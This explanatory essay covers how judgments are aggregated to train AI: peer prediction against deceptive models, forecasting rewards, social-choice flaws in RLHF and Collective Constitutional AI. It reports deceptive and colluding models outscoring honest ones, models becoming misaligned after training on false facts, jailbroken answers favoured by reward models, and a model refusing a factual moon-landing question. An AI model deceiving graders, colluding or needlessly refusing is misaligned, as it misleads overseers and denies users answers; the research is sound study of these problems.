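To test the training method, the researchers first damaged an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. The damaged model regained most of its lost accuracy with a 135-million-parameter expert. It recovered less when a 7-billion-parameter model ranked the answers by judging their quality directly.

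Direct judging did worse than chance at telling honest from deceptive participants when the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it reads because it can't solve the problem itself, so a participant is penalized more for a misleading answer.

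The detailed results are more mixed. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model competed, the honest copy scored higher on 44 to 81 per cent of the questions, depending on the models. The highest figure came from an expert with 7 billion parameters and participants with 1.5 billion, so a weak expert isn't always best. The correlation between peer prediction scores and correct answers was 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters, but −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Direct judging by the 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.24. The researchers note that correlations with a right-or-wrong label tend to be low. When they averaged by subject, the correlation for peer prediction was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

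Their claim of resistance to deception rests partly on a proof that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. This proof assumes that all the models share the same starting beliefs. A second proof allows different starting beliefs if there are enough participants and experts, and if all of them come independently from the same varied population. In both proofs, honesty means reporting one's own answer, whether or not it is correct.

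That doesn't rule out rewarding a mistake that many models share. Suppose nine of ten models have learned from the same text that employment fell in the town, and the tenth has learned from payroll records that it didn't. The expert first gives each answer a probability of 0.5. It raises the probability that another model will say "it fell" to 0.8 after reading that answer, and lowers it to 0.3 after reading "it did not fall". When each model is scored against the other nine, the mistaken models average about 0.32 each and the correct one averages −0.51. Training on these scores would teach the tenth model the mistake, even though no model was deceptive. A correct answer that explained the common error might score better by helping the expert predict that error, but nothing guarantees this. Shared misconceptions could also explain the negative correlation in general knowledge, although Qiu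 and his co-authors don't establish the cause.

When the researchers tested groups of four models with a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models outscored the honest ones once they made up half the group. A smaller expert, with 360 million parameters, was less vulnerable to deception, but its results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. The proofs cover only a participant that deceives on its own, and the researchers describe collusion as an open problem.

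Shared mistakes are common in practice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Agreement can still be useful where errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used several models to choose among 12 answers written by another model. Their consensus was the best method of choosing on every benchmark that was not already close to its ceiling, though the models' shared errors limited its accuracy.

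### Letting events decide

If a question will eventually have a known answer, a developer can reward people or models for being right, regardless of how many others agreed. The reward has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Take an economist who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a town's employment will fall next year. If she says 70 per cent, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 50 per cent it is 0.25, and if she claims to be certain it is 0.30. In general, someone who believes q and reports p has an expected penalty of

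(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q.

A rule that looks just as fair can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the economist's average penalty would be 0.42 for an honest forecast and only 0.30 for pretending to be certain.

Prediction markets reward accuracy with money. A contract might pay £1 if employment falls. If it costs 60p, a trader who thinks the chance is 75 per cent expects to make 15p and buys, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the price is too high sell. The price works as a pooled probability, and one well-informed person with enough money can move it against the majority. But traders with more money also move the price more when they are wrong, and few people may bother to trade on an obscure question.

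Developers can use outcomes to train models without waiting years for feedback. A language model's training text ends on some date, so it doesn't cover later events, even when people already know what happened. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used this to turn news reports into forecasting questions. The model makes a forecast, the known outcome determines its reward, and reinforcement learning makes successful reasoning more likely. According to the paper's abstract, a model with 8 billion parameters came to match one of OpenAI's with 120 billion, and invented fewer facts when answering ordinary questions.

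Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 110,000 questions. When they pooled seven of its predictions for each question, its average Brier score was 0.193, about the same as that of o1, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Their model was better calibrated than o1, meaning that the events it called 70 per cent likely happened closer to 70 per cent of the time.

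*Curating the Future*, a later version of the news-based work, reports that training on the raw questions made performance worse, while training on a carefully selected set improved it. The researchers also limited the model's searches to a news archive, because a current web page could reveal the answer.

### Models against forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In April 2026 the superforecasters still led the best AI system by 70.9 to 67.9 on an index where 100 is perfect, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked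 above them on questions taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats.

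AI systems can also use the crowd's forecast as a starting point. Dominus (2026) calculated that by 11 August, 442 of ForecastBench's entrants had scored worse on market questions than the market price they were given. After allowing for the number of entrants tested, none had reliably beaten that price. A good score on these questions may therefore depend heavily on the human traders' judgments already pooled in the price.

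In the most recent comparison, people and bots made their forecasts at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20.03 points. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot. Adding weaker bots hurt the team, as weaker members can hurt a jury. All 274 bots together finished 12.08 points behind the professionals.

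Training on outcomes probably doesn't explain most of this progress. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, says the most successful approach in tournaments had been to give a general-purpose model relevant information about each question, without training it specifically to forecast.

### Questions that never resolve

Anyone can check next December whether employment in a town has fallen. Whether a basic income *caused* the fall can't be checked in the same way, because nobody can observe the same town in the same year without the policy. Predictions about the effects of a nationwide basic income can be checked only if the country introduces one. No future event will settle questions of value, such as whether a chatbot should recommend the policy.

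Other questions resolve too late to be useful. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term threats to humanity. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score them on only 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes it as an open question whether models well calibrated on clear, short-term questions will also be calibrated on vague, distant ones.

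The surprisingly popular method and peer prediction can still be used on causal and historical questions, which is their main advantage over markets. But developers can't check those results directly, so they have to assume that a method that worked on state capitals or mathematics also works where nobody has the answers.

### Training a model to say what it doesn't believe

When a developer rewards a model for agreeing with a majority that is wrong, the model may already have learned the right answer from its pretraining text. In that case, training teaches it to say something it otherwise treats as false. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that this kind of training can affect a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

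The researchers sorted wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport into five levels of wrongness, and trained a separate copy of an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on each level in each subject. In trivia, for example, the Eiffel Tower was in Madrid in a mildly wrong answer and floating in the Gulf of Mexico in an extremely wrong one. They then asked the copies unrelated questions to test for misaligned behaviour, such as dishonest or harmful answers. For the copies trained on mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4 per cent at the mildest level to more than 60 per cent at the most extreme, with little loss of general ability.

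Here a model's "belief" means what its probabilities and internal activity indicate. After training, the copies gave wrong answers when they wrote freely but still assigned more probability to the right answer in multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

Extremely wrong answers differ from mildly wrong ones in other ways, so in a second experiment the researchers changed only one fact at a time. They took 12 recent events whose real outcomes the model strongly favoured, and trained copies of the model to assert a false outcome. They then measured how much each copy still believed the truth, using a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Copies that kept more of that belief gave misaligned answers more often, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another.

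The degree of misalignment also depended on how the researchers produced the false answers. For one set, they instructed a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For another, they described a world in which it was true. They removed these instructions before training, but copies trained on the second set were still less misaligned than those trained on the first for 11 of the 12 facts, and mostly came to represent the false outcome as true. Screening the data would not have revealed the danger. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any false-fact dataset, although it caught most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice that the researchers used for comparison.

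Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only training on example answers, and only with Qwen and Gemma models. They did not use annotators' majority opinions or train with a reward model, so it isn't known whether ordinary RLHF has the same effect. Correcting a model might carry a similar risk, because training it on a true update that contradicts what it has learned resembles training it on a falsehood. The researchers recommend checking whether an updated model represents the new fact as true, as well as whether it repeats the fact.

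## What happens when conflicting preferences are compressed into one score?

If one annotator wants a chatbot to make a recommendation and another wants it to stay neutral, no later event can prove one right and the other wrong. A reward model still gives each answer a single score, so training settles the conflict by some rule, often one that nobody chose.

Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers to the question "Should the country introduce a basic income?" Answer A recommends it, B gives the arguments on both sides, and C recommends against it. Fifty-five annotators rank A over B over C. The other 45 want neutrality most and a recommendation in favour least, so they rank B over C over A. Everyone judges every pair and always picks the answer they rank higher. A majority of 55 therefore prefers A to both B and C.

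### From comparisons to scores

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r is an answer's score, the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer z is

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins about 73 per cent of the time, and one that leads by 3 about 95 per cent. Training looks for the scores that minimise the sum, over all comparisons, of

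ln(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))).

This loss is small when the winner's score is well ahead and large when it is behind. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion.

No set of scores can reproduce the choices in the basic-income example. If A's score is fixed at 0, the loss is lowest when B scores about 0.53 and C about −0.99:

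| | Annotators who agree | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the first favours the wrong answer, but the averages are exactly right. B actually wins 45 per cent of its contests with A and all of its contests with C, an average of 72.5 per cent. The predicted figures, 63 and 82 per cent, have the same average.

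In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that reward learning in RLHF can pool preferences by the Borda rule, which ranks each answer by its average win rate against the others. This happens if the data are unlimited, every pair of answers comes up equally often and each answer can have any score.

In the proof, the loss is at its minimum, so its derivative with respect to each answer's score is zero. This means that an answer's predicted wins, summed over its rivals, must equal its actual wins. If each answer also has an imaginary contest against itself, which it wins half the time, its predicted total depends only on its own score and the full list of scores, and rises with its own score. The answer with more actual wins must therefore have the higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation back to Ernst Zermelo's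 1929 work on tournament results.

The average win rates are 0.55 for A, 0.725 for B and 0.225 for C. B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers A to C.

### Compromises and copies

Nobody ranks B last, while 45 people rank A last. The Borda rule tends to score answers that most people find acceptable above answers that divide them. Many people would consider that a good result for a chatbot discussing basic income, but critics reply that the rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

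B's victory also depends on C. If the developer removes C from the data, A beats B by 55 to 45, even though nobody has changed their mind about either. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with five people choosing a favourite colour. Three prefer blue to red, but adding green, which nobody ranks first, makes red the Borda winner.

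Social choice theorists call the missing property independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the group's choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can have this property and meet three other conditions unless it always follows one particular person. As Conitzer and colleagues set them out, the other conditions are that the rule must work for any set of individual rankings, produce a consistent group ranking and respect unanimous preferences. Language models add a further difficulty because the list of options is partly accidental, since annotators usually compare a sample of answers that some model happened to write.

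Such samples often contain the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose the data include nine paraphrases of A, and annotators choose at random between any two of them. Each paraphrase is compared with ten other answers and has an average win rate of 0.51. B's average falls to 0.505 because it loses narrowly to all nine paraphrases. A, the recommendation, overtakes B, the neutral answer, only because A appears more often.

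Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to answers that have many similar answers near them. If points were scattered evenly over a space of possible answers, with similar answers close together, each answer's weight would be the share of points closer to it than to any other answer. The method then multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both answers. If A, B and C originally had equal weights, the nine paraphrases would split A's third, and B would win again.

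The guarantee holds only if people's preferences change gradually across that space. It also depends on how the developer measures distance. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes its wording but can reverse its meaning, so a measure based on wording would treat opposite recommendations as copies.

### Taking a majority vote first

Many developers combine several annotators' judgments by majority vote before training the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat in majority votes. In the example, A beats both other answers, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins, and it still wins if C is removed.

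The Copeland rule ignores the size of each majority, so A's 55 to 45 win over B counts the same as B's 100 to 0 win over C. Taking the majority vote, which a developer might regard as cleaning the data, changes the chatbot's answer here from a neutral account to a recommendation.

Often only one person labels each comparison, so there are no votes to combine. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF does follow majorities in that case. But a single label can't show how a larger group would have split. If one of the 45 judged A against B, the data would record a win for B.

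### Overruling a unanimous preference

So far, each answer could have any score, regardless of the scores of other answers. A real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text, and changing the weight of one feature changes many scores. As a result, the model can score one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other.

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of an answer's length and its clarity. It learns from comparisons of four answers, whose features are measured relative to answer F:

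| Answer | Length | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 |
| F, edited | −0.001 | 0.001 |

Two-thirds of the annotators like length and care twice as much about clarity. They rank D first, then E, then the edited F, then F. The other third want the shortest answer and rank the edited F first, then F, E and D. Everyone prefers the edited F to the original because it is slightly shorter and clearer.

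Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives length a weight of about 0.35 and clarity about 0.17. The edited F loses more for being shorter than it gains for being clearer, so it scores below the original. Length gets a positive weight because D and E differ only in length, and two-thirds of the annotators prefer D, the longer one. The two versions of F are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

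In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) used a similar example with six answers to prove that scores can overrule a unanimous preference under a wide range of loss functions, including Bradley–Terry. Their proof contained one incorrect value, which later researchers say can be corrected. Ge and colleagues also showed that when scores are weighted sums of features, any rule that uses only majority verdicts can overrule a unanimous preference too. They designed a version of the Copeland rule that avoids this by considering only rankings that respect every unanimous preference.

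Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that when annotators disagree, large score differences add to the loss because some people's choices will contradict them. The model therefore has to limit large differences to where they reduce the loss most, which favours common comparisons and pairs of very different answers. Hollender and Kraiczy found that the failure can still arise with more flexible scoring, such as a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network. For weighted sums, they could rule it out if the comparisons covered all directions of difference evenly and all the differences were the same size. Real data are unlikely to meet that condition, though a developer could select comparisons to come closer to it.

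On real data, a single score seems to preserve unanimous preferences better than those held only by a majority. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) used rankings from experiments with the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements. They described each statement with 768 numerical features and trained a reward model to score it by a weighted sum of those features. The model reversed 2.24 per cent of the unanimous preferences and 22.71 per cent of the non-unanimous majority preferences. A method designed to respect both kinds of preference reduced these figures to 0.44 and 1.72 per cent. The researchers counted reversals among the comparisons used for training, so the results don't show how either method would rank new statements. Developers also often train the features along with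 the weights, which makes a reward model more flexible than this one.

### How strongly people care

A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not by how much. In the basic-income example, suppose the 55 supporters value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the others value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. The average value is 0.55 for A and 0.945 for B, so B, the compromise, is much better. Now suppose the supporters value B at only 0.1, while the others value C at 0.9 and A at 0.8, with all other values unchanged. The averages are then 0.91 for A and about 0.51 for B. Each group ranks the answers the same way in both cases, so the comparisons are also the same.

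Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American universities. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for university. If developers train the chatbot on users' comparisons of its answers, it will mention the grants less. That saves most users a little time but could deprive poorer users of the chance to get a degree. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help here, though the researchers warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

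Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much this missing information can cost. They define a method's distortion as

(highest average value that any choice of answers could achieve) / (average value the method achieves),

in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that people could get only half the value that was possible.

Their results assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and makes choices according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A number β sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. The best distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, when there are many possible answers, is

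(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

RLHF's distortion is always above this limit if there are at least three answers, and never more than its square. When β is large, it is at least roughly β, about twice the limit. The formula gives:

| β | How often people choose an answer worth 0.2 more | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 73% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
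| 10 | 88% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable annotators make the guarantee worse because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel. If people often waver between two answers they value almost equally, but rarely between a good one and a terrible one, we can partly infer the strength of their preferences from how their choices split. We can't do this with people who never waver, because they choose the same way whether they care a little or a lot.

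Gölz and colleagues prove the limit using an example in which a minority cares a great deal. Suppose β is 5, and 20 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80 per cent value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer and the majority often chooses it by mistake, so the special answer wins almost exactly half its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers are also even. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but a method that uses only one comparison per person can't identify which answer is special.

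These bounds assume that training can change the model without limit. In practice, developers penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, and RLHF's worst case then grows exponentially with β. This can happen if most comparisons involve an answer that the model can hardly ever give. The scores then fit those comparisons well but are a worse guide to choosing between the answers the model can give.

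Collecting a little more information from each person can help considerably. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify which kinds of preferences exist in a population and how common each is. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how much they care.

### Majorities that go round in circles

Some sets of preferences have no majority winner, meaning no single answer would beat each of the others in a majority vote. Suppose some annotators mainly want the chatbot to take a side on a basic income. They would most like it to recommend against one, but would rather it recommend in favour than stay neutral. Of 100 annotators, 40 now rank A over B over C, 35 rank B over C over A, and 25 rank C over A over B. Then 65 people prefer A to B, 75 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A. Each person's ranking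 is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle, a problem related to the discursive dilemma described earlier.

If most people prefer answer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, no set of scores can match these preferences. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that some set of scores matches every majority preference whenever there is no such cycle. They also showed that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, but their model assumes that people's rankings are largely random. Real annotators should produce fewer cycles because they tend to agree that a garbled answer is worse than a clear one.

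In this example the Borda rule picks B, with an average win rate of 0.55, even though 65 people prefer A to B. The maximal lottery, a method from voting theory, instead gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no answer or mixture of answers would beat a random draw from the lottery on average. Here it gives A 50 per cent, B 20 per cent and C 30 per cent. In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so A gets the highest probability because B beats C by 50 points, the largest margin.

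On average, the lottery ties with always giving B. Half the time it draws A, which beats B by 30 points, and 30 per cent of the time it draws C, which loses to B by 50. The gain of 0.5 × 30 and the loss of 0.3 × 50 are both 15. The lottery also ties with always giving A and with always giving C.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, instead of scoring each answer separately. They then train the language model against versions of itself, rewarding each version for answers that people would probably prefer to its opponent's. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither version can do better by changing its answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the method approximates a maximal lottery.

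Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion, even when the model has to stay close to its starting point. Distortion can be much lower in practice than in the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. A method that could give different groups different coffees reduced this to 1.08. Choosing among four coffees is far simpler than choosing among the possible answers to a political question.

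A maximal lottery doesn't guarantee minorities a share of the answers. In the original example, A is the majority winner, so the lottery always picks it, even though 45 people rank it last. Liu and colleagues proved that, when there are no ties, the lottery mixes answers only if there is no majority winner.

When preferences form a cycle, two users could ask the same question about basic income and get opposite recommendations. The mixture may be fair to the population, but each user sees only one answer, with no sign that people disagreed or that the answer was picked at random. This matters more for political or medical advice than for the opening line of a poem. A temperature near zero would also remove most of the lottery's randomness, because the model would nearly always give A.

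### Annotators who vote tactically

The Borda rule gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the original example, A's supporters already rank it first, but they can lower B's score by choosing C whenever they compare B with C. If 36 of the 55 do this, B's average win rate falls from 0.725 to 0.545, just below A's 0.55, and A wins.

An ordinary annotator who sees a few random pairs would struggle to do this, because they don't know which answers compete or how others will choose. An organised group might manage it, especially on a public site where people can submit their own prompts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems for systems that learn how to combine preferences. The nine paraphrases of A show how someone could change the winner without misreporting any preferences.

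Changing the voting rule won't remove the problem entirely. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if at least three options can win, any rule that doesn't use chance and doesn't always follow one person will sometimes let a voter gain by voting tactically. Random dictatorship avoids this by drawing an annotator at random and following their first choice. Nobody can gain by lying, because their vote matters only if they are drawn. In the original example it would give A 55 per cent of the time and B 45 per cent, so the minority would get a share. But it ignores everything except first choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second would never win.

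*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) discusses random dictatorship and a less drastic alternative, the Median-of-MLEs, which takes a median of separate estimates. The Median-of-MLEs is approximately strategyproof, meaning that an annotator gains little by lying. The median resists exaggeration here for the same reason it does with numerical guesses.

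### Narrower answers

The language model is then trained on the reward model's scores. In an idealised version of RLHF, this training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(s × r), where r is the answer's score and s sets how strongly training favours high scores. The results are then rescaled to sum to 1.

Between answers A and B alone, 55 per cent of people prefer A and 45 per cent prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model fits this split exactly with a score difference of 0.20. If the language model starts out giving each answer half the time, training at a strength of 1 makes it produce A 55 per cent of the time, the same share as in the population. At a strength of 5 it produces A 73 per cent of the time, and at 20, 98 per cent. The reward model's scores represent the disagreement correctly, but strong optimisation makes the language model give the narrow majority's answer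 almost every time. Researchers call this preference collapse.

Liu and colleagues point out that RLHF tends to settle on a single answer, whether or not there is a majority winner, unless a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. The penalty preserves variety, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that the result is a compromise between the highest-scoring answer and whatever the pretrained model was likely to write, which has no particular connection to what people want. Using separate reward models for different groups could preserve more of the disagreement, as a later section discusses.

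### How much do annotators really disagree?

One reply is that most training tasks cause little conflict, because few people want a wrong sum or a program that crashes. Halpern and colleagues accept that reward learning has worked well where evaluators largely agree, but add that unanimity is probably rare.

This reply also has theoretical support. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that reward learning ranks answers by their average value to people if individual departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. Careless mistakes may meet these conditions, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because one type of answer matters far more to one group.

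How common disagreement appears to be depends heavily on the task and the measure. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one, using comparisons that Anthropic had collected separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. On the helpfulness data, they attributed 11 per cent of the variation in scores to factors missing from the reward model's input, such as differences between annotators, using one version of their method, and 37 per cent using another. When they combined the two datasets, the figures rose to 47 and 59 per cent, although much of the conflict in the combined data came from the different instructions for each dataset.

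Combining the datasets made an ordinary reward model more likely to prefer harmful answers. The researchers tested whether reward models preferred safe answers to "jailbroken" ones, in which a prompt had tricked a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the harmlessness data preferred the jailbroken answer in 3.7 per cent of cases, but one trained on both datasets did so in 25.1 per cent. Giving each answer a range of scores and judging it by the low end reduced this to 13.4 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

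People disagree more about public policy. The error rates that Nasipuri and colleagues report for the Habermas Machine data imply that all five people agreed on only about a quarter of the pairs of statements. They would have agreed on about 6 per cent if everyone had chosen at random, so they had some shared sense of what made a good statement.

A finished dataset can also overstate how much people agree. InstructGPT's developers preferred annotators who agreed with them, and majority voting removes minority opinions before training.

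## How has public input been turned into written rules for a model?

Written rules are easier to inspect than a reward model's scores, which don't show why one answer beat another. People can also argue about the rules before a developer trains a model on them. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic both began asking members of the public what such rules should be.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop tools for turning public input into rules for models, including video discussions and crowdsourced audits of models. *Positive Alignment* (2026) reports that, in a separate project the same year as these grants, about 1,000 people ranked the risks of AI for OpenAI. They worried about misuse and about relying on AI too much, and they wanted regulation. The Collective Intelligence Project, based in San Francisco, ran the survey.

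In a more ambitious experiment, the same organisation worked with Anthropic to train a model on rules that ordinary Americans had written and voted for. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe they were the first to train a language model this way.

### Writing a constitution by vote

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes a process in which 1,002 people responded to the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, an open-source website where people vote on one another's short statements. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes, they could add their own statements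 for others to vote on.

The researchers wrote 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted another 1,127. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and off-topic statements, which left 275. They also removed some clear requests, such as that the AI should report illegal activity, because they thought a constitution couldn't give a model the means to carry them out.

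Polis then groups people who vote alike. The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Principal component analysis finds the two directions in which the rows differ most and uses them to place every participant on a flat map, where people with similar votes are close together. K-means clustering then divides the map into groups. It assigns each person to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. In this case there were two groups, one almost twice as large as the other. Like Community Notes, Polis does this without information about anyone's politics.

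Each statement gets a score called group-aware consensus. For a statement s it is

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …,

where each term is the estimated probability that a random member of that group would agree. A score of 1 means that everyone agrees, and a score of 0 means that nobody in at least one group does.

Suppose 99 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement. It has about 89 per cent support overall but scores 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.69. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution. If both groups agree equally, a statement needs about 85 per cent support to pass.

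Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95, the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, because they knew their training method worked with a document of that size. They acknowledge that no particular cut-off was correct.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. The score prevents a larger group from simply outvoting a smaller one, but a rule can pass even if about 15 per cent of each group don't support it, and people with unusual views won't have their own group when the program finds only two groups.

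Requiring agreement across groups also excludes rules on the most disputed questions. If the two groups had split over whether a chatbot should recommend policies, the constitution would have contained no rule on this, but a model trained on it would still have to respond when a user asked about a basic income.

The votes showed little open conflict. On the median statement, the shares of people who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues conclude that people mostly agreed about how chatbots should behave. But general statements are easier to agree on, since almost anyone can support an "unbiased" chatbot while disagreeing about what bias is.

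The researchers then merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't gain weight just because several people had submitted it. Repeated answers can distort a reward model in the same way, as with the nine paraphrases in the previous section. Finally, they reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

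### What the public's rules changed

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's standard one. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, being easy to understand and adapting to people with disabilities. Over half of its principles described what the model should do, while the standard constitution focused more on what to avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution using Constitutional AI, the method behind Anthropic's first constitution. The two models were otherwise trained the same way, including the pretraining text, the human feedback on helpfulness and the random seeds, so any difference between them should come from the constitutions.

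| | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU test) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K test) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Elo scores summarise how often people preferred one model's answers to another's, with Claude Instant 1.2, an existing Anthropic model, set at 0. The model trained on the standard constitution scored 22 points higher on harmlessness, a difference that was barely statistically significant, although the paper's abstract describes the two constitutions as equivalent on these measures. A gap that small means people would choose the standard model's answer about 53 per cent of the time.

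On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public constitution's attention to people with disabilities.

Another test, OpinionQA, compares a model's answers to opinion polls with Americans' answers. For every political group, the public model's match was two or three percentage points lower than the standard model's. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. Following the public's rules therefore made the model's answers less like the public's, which is reasonable if people want a chatbot to be impartial rather than repeat their own views.

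The public model gave fuller answers than the standard model when a controversial question had a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. On basic income, these tendencies might lead the public model to report the evidence on employment and then decline to recommend a policy.

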